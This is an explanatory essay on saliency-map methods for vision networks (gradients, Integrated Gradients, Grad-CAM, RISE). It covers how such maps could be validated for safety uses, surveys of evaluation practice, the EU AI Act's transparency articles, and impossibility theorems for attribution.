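# Can saliency maps be validated well enough to make neural network classifiers and object detectors safer?

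## What saliency maps are and how they might make vision systems safer

A saliency map is a grid of scores for how much each pixel or region of an image influenced one output of a neural network. People usually view it as a heat map laid over the image, with red on the parts that score highest. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) describes these maps as among the most widely used tools for interpreting image classifiers. They are appealing because a heat map takes a second to look at, while the networks contain millions of numbers that nobody can read. In the study of human vision, the term instead means a map of the places where people's eyes land first.

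Many researchers hope that saliency maps can expose faults in vision systems before those faults hurt anyone. For this to work, a map must accurately show what the network relied on, but an inaccurate map can also look convincing.

### Classifiers, detectors and attributions

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable weights, which a training procedure sets by working through examples and reducing the errors. A classifier is a network that assigns a label, with a score, to a whole image. Internally it computes a raw score $S_c$ for every class $c$ on a fixed list, and a last step called the softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to one:

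$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_{c'} \exp S_{c'}}$$

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, trained a classifier of this kind on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They used its raw scores rather than its probabilities, because a class's probability also rises when the raw scores of the other classes fall.

An object detector returns boxes around objects, each with its own label and score. A car needs a detector because the label "pedestrian" for a whole camera frame doesn't show where the pedestrian is. A detector may return dozens of boxes for one frame, so a saliency map for a detector has to explain one chosen box, including its position. Researchers have adapted the methods below to do this, and D-RISE is the best-known example.

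An attribution method takes a network and an input and returns a saliency map. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define its result as a list of numbers $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$, one per input value, where $a_i$ is the contribution of input $x_i$ to the prediction. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the list has 150,528 numbers. They measure the contribution against a baseline, a reference input such as a black image that stands for the absence of information. The definition leaves open what counts as a "contribution", and the answer differs between families of methods.

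### Four ways to compute a map

The oldest of the four families uses the plain gradient. If the class score were a linear function of the image, $S_c(I) = w^T I + b$, the size of each weight in $w$ would give the importance of its pixel directly. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels:

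$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Simonyan and colleagues computed these derivatives by backpropagation, the chain-rule calculation used in training, but kept the weights fixed and differentiated with respect to the pixels. They took absolute values and, for a colour image, kept the largest of the three channel values at each pixel. Computing the map takes one backward pass. A high value marks a pixel where a very small change would move the class score a lot.

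The gradient measures only how a classifier's output responds to very small changes in the image, and that response can be slight. Sankaran's lecture notes, *Saliency Maps* (2026), identify the softmax as one cause. When a classifier is very confident, its probability barely responds to small changes, so the gradient can be close to zero even on the pixels that matter most.

Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, gets around the flat spot by starting somewhere else. The user picks a baseline $x'$, usually the black image, and considers all the images on the straight line from the baseline to the actual input $x$, which look like the photograph at increasing brightness. The method averages the gradient along that line and multiplies the average by the pixel's difference from the baseline:

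$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In practice, the integral is approximated by a sum over images equally spaced along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 images are usually enough to come within 5% of the integral. *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020), a field guide for newcomers, describes the score as the network's cumulative sensitivity to a feature along the path. When the integral is computed exactly, the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the network's output on the image and its output on the baseline. This property is called completeness, and it lets users check the approximation: if the scores don't add up to the difference, the sum used too few images.

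The choice of baseline matters, however. A pixel that already has the baseline's value gets a factor of zero in front of the integral, so with a black baseline a fully black pixel always scores zero, regardless of how the network used it. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), whose DeepLIFT method also uses a reference input, suggests that users choose the reference by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?"

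Grad-CAM works at a coarser level than pixels. It applies to convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters across the image. Each filter $k$ produces a feature map $A^k$, a grid of numbers for how strongly the filter responded at each place. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, chose the last convolutional layer, on the reasoning that its filters respond to object parts while the grid still keeps track of location. The method first computes the gradient of the class score $y^c$ with respect to every cell of every feature map, and averages over the $Z$ cells of each map to get one weight per filter:

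$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then adds up the feature maps with these weights and sets negative totals to zero, so that only evidence in favour of the class remains:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

For VGG-16, a standard network of the time, the result is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which software stretches over the photograph so that each cell covers about 16 by 16 pixels. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, the Grad-CAM map for "cat" highlights the cat and the map for "dog" highlights the dog. Earlier gradient pictures did not separate the two animals in this way. The grid is too coarse to show the stripes that make the animal a tiger cat, so Selvaraju and colleagues also offered Guided Grad-CAM, a sharper variant that multiplies the coarse map by a fine-grained gradient picture.

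Random masking needs no access to the inside of the network at all. Its ancestor is the occlusion experiment, which Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus ran in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013): cover one portion of the image, run the classifier again, and see how the output changes. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, covered many portions at once, at random. They defined the importance of a pixel $\lambda$ as the average score over all random masks $M$ that leave the pixel visible:

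$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(I \odot M)\mid M(\lambda) = 1\big]$$

Here $I \odot M$ is the image with the masked parts dimmed to black. To estimate the average, RISE draws a grid of 7 by 7 cells, switches each cell on or off with equal probability, enlarges the grid smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image and crops it at a random offset. It multiplies the image by this mask, runs the network and records the score. Write $s_i$ for the score recorded with mask $M_i$, and $p$ for the chance that a cell is switched on, here one half. After $N$ masks the estimate is

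$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{M_1(\lambda)\, s_1 + \dots + M_N(\lambda)\, s_N}{pN}$$

The small grid helps because switching every pixel separately would allow far too many masks to sample well, and the resulting speckle can disturb a network in ways unrelated to the missing content. Enlarging the grid smoothly leaves some pixels partly dimmed, so the estimate departs slightly from the definition. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes that the score is exactly the mean prediction with the pixel included only if one ignores this step. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, a deeper network, and still found some maps noisy. A gradient map of the same image takes a single backward pass.

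### A small example by hand

Four definitions of importance can give different answers about the same network, even when nobody has made a mistake. Take a network with two inputs and the output

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2)$$

The output rises with the sum of the inputs until it reaches 1 and then stays there. Shrikumar and colleagues used a network of this shape to show how a signal can saturate. For example, let $f$ be the disease score for an X-ray, with $x_1 = 1$ if a lesion is visible and $x_2 = 1$ if a hospital tag is visible. Either one is enough for the full score. Suppose both are present, so the input is $(1, 1)$, and the baseline is $(0, 0)$.

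The *gradient* at $(1,1)$ is $(0, 0)$. The inputs sum to 2, well past the point where the output levels off at 1, so moving either input to 0.99 or 1.01 doesn't change the output.

*Removing one input at a time* again gives $(0, 0)$. The score does not drop without the lesion, since $f(0,1) = 1$, or without the tag, since $f(1,0) = 1$.

*Integrated Gradients.* The path from the baseline runs through the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$, where the output is $\min(1, 2\alpha)$. For $\alpha$ below one half both partial derivatives are 1, and above one half both are 0. Each input therefore gets

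$$(1 - 0)\int_0^{1/2} 1\, d\alpha = 0.5$$

and the answer is $(0.5,\ 0.5)$. The two scores add up to 1, which is $f(1,1) - f(0,0)$, as completeness requires.

All three results are correct. The gradient shows that a slight change to this image would not alter the output. Removal shows that the output does not depend on either cue alone while the other stays in place. Integrated Gradients divides the credit for the rise from 0 to 1, and since the two inputs play the same role, the only sensible split is an equal one. RISE, with each input kept half the time, gives $(1, 1)$, because keeping either input guarantees the full score. An irrelevant third input would get 0.75 from RISE, the average over all masks, so a RISE score is meaningful only relative to the rest of the map. The toy network has no feature maps for Grad-CAM to use, but Grad-CAM's filter weights are gradients at the actual image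 and can vanish for the same reason.

It is dangerous to mistake the answer to one question for the answer to another. If an auditor checking whether the classifier uses the hospital tag reads the zero from the gradient or from the removal as a "no", they will pass a classifier that gives a healthy patient with a tag the full score for disease. Integrated Gradients would have revealed the problem here, but it can mislead the auditor in other cases. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input $(1, 3)$, an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, it assigns all the credit to $x_1$ and none to $x_2$, although removing $x_2$ takes the output to zero. Shapley-Shubik, a rival method from the theory of cost sharing, splits the credit equally, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result to the other is somewhat subjective.

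### Four uses, and what each one needs

Saliency maps might make vision systems safer in four ways. Before release, developers could use them to look for shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the collected data but not in the task itself. After a failure, engineers could use them to diagnose the cause and guide the repair. While the system runs, a program could monitor the maps and raise a warning. A person who works with the system, such as a radiologist, could also use the map to notice when the network is wrong.

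Each of these uses depends on four conditions. The map must be faithful, meaning that it shows what the network relied on. A person or program must read it correctly. A person or mechanism must then act on that reading, and the action must reduce failures.

| Use | What the map must report | Correct reading | Action | Result that counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding shortcuts before release | The cues the network uses across many images, including cues nobody suspected | A developer recognises a cue as illegitimate | The team delays release, or collects better data and retrains | Higher accuracy where the shortcut no longer works |
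| Diagnosing failures and guiding repair | The evidence behind a known wrong output | An engineer infers the right cause from the marked region | The team changes the data, the labels or the design | Fewer errors of that kind, with no new ones in exchange |
| Warning at run time | The evidence for one output, within the time available | A program separates abnormal maps from normal ones | The system slows down, stops or asks for a second check | Less harm, at a tolerable rate of false alarms |
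| Helping a user catch errors | The evidence for the output in front of the user | The user notices bad evidence and does not take a tidy map as proof | The user overrules the network when it is wrong, and only then | Fewer mistakes by person and network together than without the map |

The whole chain is less likely to hold than any one of its links. If each of the four links held nine times in ten, independently of the others, the chain would hold about two times in three. Even a careful study of one link does not show whether the other three hold.

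The first use matters because ordinary testing can miss shortcuts. Developers usually measure accuracy on images held back from the same collection that supplied the training data, where a shortcut works as well as it did in training, so accuracy alone will not reveal it. A saliency map might, as in Sankaran's example of a chest X-ray classifier for COVID-19 that had learned a hospital-specific tag. In a small experiment, Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps to find a shortcut and then corrected it. The maps showed that a doctor-or-nurse classifier was focusing on faces and hairstyles, so they added male nurses and female doctors to the training images, and test accuracy rose from 82% to 90%. It is hard to say how much of that gain was due to the maps, since counting the errors by sex would have led to the same correction.

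Petsiuk and colleagues give an example of the second use, diagnosis. ResNet-50 assigned some probability to "cow" for a photograph of a flock of sheep, and the RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. They suggested that the training data might contain few black sheep, but did not test this. The map shows where the evidence for the wrong label is, but not why the network treats it as evidence, and an engineer who guesses wrongly about the reason will collect the wrong images. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their own method also leaves out the interactions between inputs and the logic that the network applies to them. Even so, attributions sometimes lead quickly to a cause. In a network that screened molecules, Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that atoms with different neighbours received identical scores, and traced this to a flaw in the architecture that kept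 information about the neighbours from reaching the atoms.

Warning at run time is the most demanding use of saliency maps. Some methods are too slow for it. A method that uses 8,000 masks per image would need 240,000 runs of the network every second to keep up with a camera that delivers 30 frames a second. The choice of map also matters. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat until VGG-16 labelled it "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999. The Grad-CAM maps for "dog" and "cat" still highlighted the two animals. Selvaraju and colleagues count this as robustness, and for some purposes it is, but a monitor that checked those maps would not detect that the network had failed completely.

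A saliency map might conceivably warn users of errors without being faithful to how the system reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, imagine a text classifier whose heat map marks random content words when the output is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this map because it looks worse whenever the system errs, so a map's usefulness as a warning does not prove that it is faithful. Such a warning would also be hard to rely on in new conditions, where nobody has checked that bad-looking maps still accompany wrong outputs, and it would not help anyone repair the system.

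The last use has the most natural appeal in medicine. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, and proposed that specialists could use the maps to build trust in the predictions and to settle borderline grades. Building trust can work against catching errors, since a user who trusts the network more will overrule it less. In an early experiment, Selvaraju and colleagues showed 54 online workers explanations from two networks, VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet, and asked which network seemed more reliable, on a scale from −2 to +2. The workers favoured VGG-16 by an average of 1.27 points with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with an older method. Both networks had labelled all the images correctly, which was a sensible way to isolate the effect of the maps, but it meant that the experiment could not test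 whether the maps helped workers catch errors.

### A faithful map of a faulty network should look wrong

Faithfulness is easy to confuse with plausibility, which is how closely a map matches what a person would expect to see highlighted. Jacovi and Goldberg define plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an interpretation can be convincing regardless of whether the model was right or the interpretation is faithful. For images, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) gives a stricter definition, under which a faithful explanation identifies all the regions that substantially influence the output and no others.

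In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin built a classifier for which the two properties conflict. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on just 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal. A faithful map of this classifier should mark the snow and leave the animal blank, even though this will look wrong to anyone who knows what a wolf is. A map that marked the ears and muzzle would look much better but would hide the fault.

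They then showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course, first without explanations and then with them. The explanations came from LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one image. Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a cue it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. No comparison group saw the photographs twice without explanations, so some of the change may have come from the second viewing. The students could learn something from the map only because it looked wrong.

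Agreement with human expectations therefore cannot measure faithfulness. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels a photograph "car" partly because the car is on a road. A faithful map will highlight the road, and a test that compares the map with a hand-drawn box around the car will give it a lower score for doing so. Jacovi and Goldberg go further and exclude human judgement from the evaluation of faithfulness, because people who already understood the model would not need an interpretation. They describe a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and suggest that this may be the worst case, because the judge would mistake the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

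A saliency map that misses a lesion in a breast X-ray could be a faithful map of a classifier that ignores lesions, or a bad map of a good classifier. Sundararajan and colleagues ran into the same difficulty in 2017, when they could find no empirical test that reliably distinguished a faulty model from a faulty attribution method. A developer who sees a map highlight the snow, and has no independent evidence about the method, cannot tell whether to repair the network or discard the map. The remedy is to test the network and the map separately. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), an audit of maps for breast X-rays, does this with two measurements. One tests whether the map marks the pixels that the classifier uses. The other tests, without the map, whether the classifier uses the lesion. It fills in the lesion from the surrounding tissue and compares the drop in score with the drop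 from filling in regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast.

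## What a validated method would have to show

Anyone who tests a map separately from the network has to decide what counts as a good result. That depends on what the attribution method is for, as with any other measuring instrument. A thermometer that is off by one degree is fine for roasting meat but useless for detecting a mild fever. Validating an attribution method means gathering evidence that it is accurate enough for a stated use, under the conditions of that use.

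### Five requirements

For the safety uses described above, a method should meet five requirements. They are listed roughly in order of how much work they take to check, starting with the least. The last column gives a reason not to stop after the early checks.

| Requirement | Study that can establish it | Bad method that could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| The maps are repeatable | Repeated runs on the same network and image | One that draws the same blob in the middle of every image |
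| The maps depend on what the network learned | A comparison of maps before and after scrambling the network's weights or training labels | One that uses the weights as the seed for a random pattern |
| The highlighted regions affect the output more than regions chosen without the network | An experiment that alters parts of the image and records the output | One that marks influential pixels in a way nobody can interpret |
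| Users find faults that nobody told them about, at a known false-alarm rate | A blind test on a mixture of sound networks and networks with planted faults | One that finds only what a table of error rates would have shown |
| Users make better decisions than they would with a simpler tool | A randomised trial under the conditions of use | One that stops helping when the hospital buys a new scanner |

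Checking repeatability takes only computing time. A plain gradient map involves no chance, so two runs agree up to rounding. A RISE map depends on which random masks the program draws. Its sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of masks, so halving the noise in a map made from 4,000 masks requires 16,000. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) distinguish this variation from disagreement between methods. Two methods can disagree without either being at fault, as in the worked example above, but a method that ranks the pixels differently on every run with identical settings is unstable.

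The maps must also depend on the network. An edge drawing of a cat looks like a reasonable map for the label "cat", even if the network's weights are random numbers. In a randomisation test, the experimenter scrambles the weights, or trains a new network on scrambled labels, and checks whether the map changes. This is a weak test, because it shows only that the map changes, not that it changes in the right way.

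Altering the image comes closer to showing what the network relied on. The experimenter deletes or blurs the regions that the map ranks highest and records how far the score falls. The fall means little by itself, because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so covering the middle of almost any photograph lowers a classifier's score. A fair experiment therefore compares each method with control maps made without the network, such as random noise, a central blob or an edge drawing. In an invented example, deleting the map's top tenth of pixels lowers the score by 0.40 and deleting a central blob of the same size lowers it by 0.35, so the map beats the blob by only 0.05.

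A test of whether saliency maps help reviewers find faults should keep the faults secret from them. A reviewer who already suspects that an X-ray classifier uses hospital tags can cover the tags and run the network again, without needing a map. Experimenters therefore plant shortcuts like this in some networks, leave others sound, and give reviewers both without saying which is which. The sound networks are needed because a reviewer who raised the alarm every time would catch every fault. Even if a reviewer raises no false alarms, it takes at least 59 sound networks to rule out a false-alarm rate of 5% at the usual 95% confidence level.

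The last requirement is to compare the maps with other tools people could have used for the same time and money. In the doctor-and-nurse example, the alternative would have been a count of the errors by sex. Other alternatives are the network's confidence score or an hour spent looking through the images it got wrong. A trial that randomly assigns people to the maps or the alternative can establish which works better, but such trials are expensive. To have the conventional 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 80% to 85% correct decisions, a trial needs about 900 independent decisions in each group. Sarpong and Commey name cost and low statistical power as the drawbacks of studies with real users.

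The first four requirements matter even if a trial shows that the maps lead to better decisions, because a trial covers only the network, images and users included in it. Users may not care why the maps help, but a developer who retrains the network will need some reason to expect the benefit to last. Evidence that the maps track what the network uses would be a good reason.

### How often an alarm would be right

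When shortcuts are rare, most alarms can be false even if reviewers correctly clear most of the sound networks. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 networks under review have a shortcut. Reviewers with saliency maps flag 80% of those 50, but also 20% of the 950 sound networks. That makes 40 correct alarms and 190 false ones, so only about 17% of the alarms are correct.

In general, let $\pi$ be the share of networks with a shortcut, $s$ the share of those that the reviewers catch, and $f$ the share of sound networks on which they raise a false alarm. The chance that an alarm is right is

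$$P(\text{shortcut}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f} = \frac{0.05 \times 0.8}{0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.2} \approx 0.17$$

Catching every shortcut would raise this figure only to 21%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 20% to 5% would raise it to 46%. A study that reports only how many planted faults people found therefore omits the false-alarm rate, which matters more here.

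The mixture of networks in an experiment can also make a method look better than it is. If experimenters plant a shortcut in half of the networks, reviewers with the same skill will be right in 80% of their alarms. To estimate how the method would do in practice, readers need $s$ and $f$ separately, and a realistic guess at $\pi$.

Whether 17% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. If the team follows up each alarm by covering the suspicious cue and measuring accuracy again, it will find one real shortcut for about every six alarms, compared with one for every 20 networks picked at random. That could be a good use of maps. If the team instead discards every flagged network, it loses 190 sound networks to get rid of 40 faulty ones. Of the 770 networks that the reviewers pass, 10 have a shortcut, so a network that passes has a 1.3% chance of having one, down from 5% before review.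 That may still be far too high for a system that could injure people.

### Arguments for a demanding standard

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that researchers who study the workings of neural networks have relied too much on intuition and too little on claims that an experiment could refute. They use the bell curve to show how intuition can mislead. In one dimension, most of its probability lies near the centre, but in a thousand dimensions nearly all of it lies in a thin shell some distance from the centre, contrary to what people expect. Neural networks also have many dimensions, so simple pictures of them may mislead in a similar way.

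Leavitt and Morcos argue that heat maps make this worse because a vivid picture can give people a strong feeling of understanding even when it is wrong. Inspecting maps by eye also lets researchers choose examples that fit their expectations, sometimes without noticing. Leavitt and Morcos recommend measuring results across many images, comparing them with a meaningful baseline, and running controlled experiments with people if the method is meant to inform people. They also advise researchers to be more sceptical of a result the more intuitive it feels.

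They mainly recommend turning each claim into a prediction that could fail. Their example is neurons that respond to one feature, such as curves. The claim that these neurons are the "foundation" of a network cannot fail, because nobody knows what it rules out. A better claim is that switching off the curve neurons will lower accuracy on round objects, and that more selective neurons will cause a larger drop. The best version adds a rival explanation, that the network spreads each feature over many neurons, and an experiment that would come out differently if the rival were true.

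The same treatment works for saliency maps. "The map shows what the classifier looks at" is too vague to test. A stronger claim is that blurring the tenth of pixels the map ranks highest lowers the classifier's score more than blurring the same number of pixels along edges in the image. If both lower the score equally, the method may be doing little more than finding edges.

In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, said that he valued interpretability tools mainly for finding bugs, including those that ordinary test sets miss, and for guiding repairs. He wanted more benchmarks and practical applications because they show whether the field is making progress. He argued that it is hard to know whether a finding is useful until somebody applies it. He saw some good proofs of concept but thought that the field was not yet reliably producing tools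 that met this standard. He had also helped to build a benchmark that tests whether interpretability tools can find hidden behaviours planted in networks.

Filan objected that a basic science of what happens inside neural networks could also be valuable. Casper agreed, but thought that AI safety research had shifted too far towards basic understanding. He said people had been making similar promises for basic research since about 2017, without any particularly remarkable progress.

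A method can meet one of these two standards without meeting the other. It might pass every deletion experiment but never lead anyone to a bug, because its maps only confirm what developers already knew. It might also help a team find a bug by luck, as when a misleading map prompts someone to look more closely at the data. Evidence on causal effects therefore doesn't show that a method helps find faults, and a single success story is not enough to establish either.

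Sarpong and Commey propose a more modest standard, a checklist of ten items that researchers should report whenever they use an attribution method. Seven describe the question and the method, such as which output score the map explains, what counts as a feature, which baseline the researchers used, and how many random samples they drew. Sarpong and Commey argue that a reader cannot tell what quantity the map represents without these details. The other three concern evidence and require researchers to report at least one randomisation test, at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability, and any known weaknesses that apply to their case.

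The checklist would make results easier to reproduce and compare, but it sets no pass marks. In a worked example, Sarpong and Commey report that Integrated Gradients scored 0.74 on an insertion test. This test restores regions to an empty image in the map's ranked order and records how fast the class score rises. The example includes no control map, so a reader cannot tell whether 0.74 is good. No item covers whether the maps helped people find faults or make better decisions. The checklist is also recent, and Sarpong and Commey present it as a proposal, not an agreed standard.

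Five requirements may be too many when a map only suggests where to look and a separate test then checks the suspicion. Programmers find bugs with crude tools, and nobody demands a randomised trial first. A bad map wastes the team's time, but the separate test protects against acting on it. That protection is missing when the team takes a set of normal-looking maps as a sign that the network is safe, because nobody runs a follow-up test when there is no alarm. A second test is also rarely available when a map is used in a run-time monitor or by a doctor with a patient waiting, so all these uses need the fuller evidence.

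### How often researchers validate explanations

Most published methods fall far short of this standard. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched Scopus, a large database of research papers, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, a field that includes saliency maps and many other kinds of explanation. Only 253 had terms in their titles or abstracts that suggested an evaluation with people. The team read these and found that 128, or 0.7% of all the papers, included some test of their explanations on people.

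The true share is probably higher. A paper reached the shortlist only if its title or abstract contained a phrase like "user evaluation" or "human experiment", and the search terms did not include "user study", a common name for this kind of test. Nobody on the team read the other 18,000 papers. Suh and colleagues reply that even a share ten times as high would be only 7%.

They also cite an earlier survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences. One in five of those papers evaluated a method with users, nearly 30 times the rate that Suh and colleagues found. One in three offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few attractive examples. The two surveys covered different papers and searched them differently, so neither rate of user testing is a good estimate for saliency maps in particular, but in both surveys most papers had no test with users.

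Tests with people can also be poor. Of the 128 papers that included such a test, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. In many, participants only said whether they found the method explainable, or which of two explanations they preferred when one was clearly worse. Such answers measure plausibility, not faithfulness. This survey counts a paper with an excellent deletion experiment and no human participants as a failure, although the experiment may be better evidence about faithfulness than participants' opinions are.

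Medical imaging does not seem to be an exception, despite the high stakes. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Fahad, Sadib and colleagues, 2026), a small and rather loosely conducted review, found that only one of 24 studies evaluated explanations with clinicians.

### What the law asks of explanations

The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, and two of its articles bear on explanations. The first, whose current text is on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy, including the metrics used to test and validate it. They must also describe, "where applicable", what the system can do to provide information "relevant to explain its output".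 A provider therefore has to report an accuracy metric for a classifier but not for its saliency maps.

The other provision, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, concerns human oversight. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interpret its output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". They must also be able to override the output and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. A tidy saliency map could strengthen this bias.

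Neither article requires a provider to supply saliency maps or names a test that an attribution method has to pass. Article 13 does require the instructions to contain "correct" information, so a provider who claimed that an unfaithful map showed the basis for a diagnosis could arguably be in breach. But somebody would first have to prove that the map was unfaithful, and neither article gives a method for doing so. Researchers are still working on how to check compliance with the oversight rules more generally, as in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). The Act provides for Commission guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, and these could in principle name a test.

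The two articles do not apply yet. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for many high-risk systems. The start date for stand-alone systems in areas such as law enforcement and employment moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For high-risk systems in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to an unofficial online edition of *Article 14*.

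Articles 13 and 14 do not apply directly to some of the most safety-critical vision systems. The Act lists motor vehicles and civil aviation in Section B of Annex I, and under the amended text on EUR-Lex, only a few provisions apply directly to products in that section. A pedestrian detector in a car is therefore subject to the rules for cars. In aviation, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes more detailed rules. Developers in these sectors also use specialised documents, such as ISO/PAS 8800 on AI in road vehicles and guidance from the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA.

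Medical devices belong to Section A, where the two articles do apply, but the Commission may limit their application if existing law on a product gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify any such limits. A medical classifier already on the market in August 2028 will come under the Act's high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

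## Mathematical results on what attributions can tell us

Experiments are slow, and their results hold only for the networks they include, whereas a proof can cover every network. Some researchers have therefore tried to justify attribution methods mathematically. They list properties that any sensible method should have, called axioms, and prove that their method has them. Other proofs have since shown that some of these axioms guarantee little.

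### Axioms in place of experiments

The best-known axiom is completeness, which requires the scores to add up to the change in output from the baseline. Integrated Gradients satisfies it, and so does SHAP, another popular method. SHAP starts from the baseline, adds the inputs one at a time, and records how much each one changes the output. It then averages these changes over every possible order. The averages are Shapley values, which come from a rule in game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members.

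Sundararajan and colleagues also proposed an axiom called sensitivity, which has two parts. If the image and the baseline differ in only one input and the outputs differ too, that input must get a non-zero score. An input that never affects the network's output must get a score of zero. The plain gradient fails the first part because it is zero wherever the output has levelled off. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) consider axioms like these meaningful sanity checks, but point out that they don't define what a correct explanation is.

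Completeness only checks that the attributions add up to the right total. A method that gave every pixel an equal share would pass, and so would one that gave everything to the top-left pixel. The other axioms rule out these methods but still allow several others, which can disagree, as Integrated Gradients and the equal split did for $\min(x_1, x_2)$. Even the name "Shapley value" does not identify a single method. Sarpong and Commey cite a catalogue of four different quantities that researchers have called Shapley values for model explanation.

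A complete set of scores can also hide a real effect. Take the function

$$f(x_1, x_2) = -x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$$

with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, where $x_1$ marks a hospital tag on an X-ray and $x_2$ a lesion. The output is 2. Along the path of Integrated Gradients, the slope for the tag is $-1 + 2\alpha$, which averages to zero. SHAP also gives the tag zero, because adding it first lowers the output by 1 and adding it after the lesion raises the output by 1. Both methods return $(0, 2)$, which adds up correctly. Yet removing the tag from this image would halve the output, from 2 to 1.

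People do take such zeros to mean "not used". *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a published analysis of clinical trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival results.

### When complete methods do no better than guessing

A network with one input is enough to show the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual input $x = 1$, and compare two functions:

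$$f(t) = t \qquad\qquad g(t) = 4t - 3t^2$$

Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Since each has only one input, every complete method must give that input a score of 1 in both cases. But the slope of $f$ at $x = 1$ is $+1$, while the slope of $g$ is $4 - 6 = -2$. Raising the input to 1.1 would raise $f$ to 1.1 and lower $g$ to 0.77. A user therefore can't tell from the score whether raising this input slightly would raise or lower the output.

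An attribution can also be 0 even though the function's output changes with its input near $x$. The function $\max(t, 1-t)$ equals $t$ whenever $t$ is above one half, so it behaves exactly like $f$ near $x = 1$. But it equals 1 at both $x = 1$ and the baseline, so its attribution is 0.

Bilodeau and colleagues turned this into a general theorem about methods that are complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that when the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

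The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the input must be able to vary within some interval around its actual value, and the baseline must lie at least partly outside that interval. A black baseline meets this condition for any pixel that is not nearly black. Second, the class of networks must include functions that behave in any chosen way near the image and are piecewise linear further out. Ordinary networks of moderate size can represent such functions.

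Now suppose that a user wants to distinguish between two behaviours near the image. For example, the output may stay constant as one pixel changes, or it may rise. The user sees only the attribution and may apply any decision rule to it. Let sensitivity, in the statistical sense, be the rule's lowest chance of raising an alarm on any network with the second behaviour. Let specificity be its lowest chance of staying silent on any network with the first. The theorem states that

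$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin achieves one half on both. No rule based on the attribution can guarantee a better trade-off than guessing.

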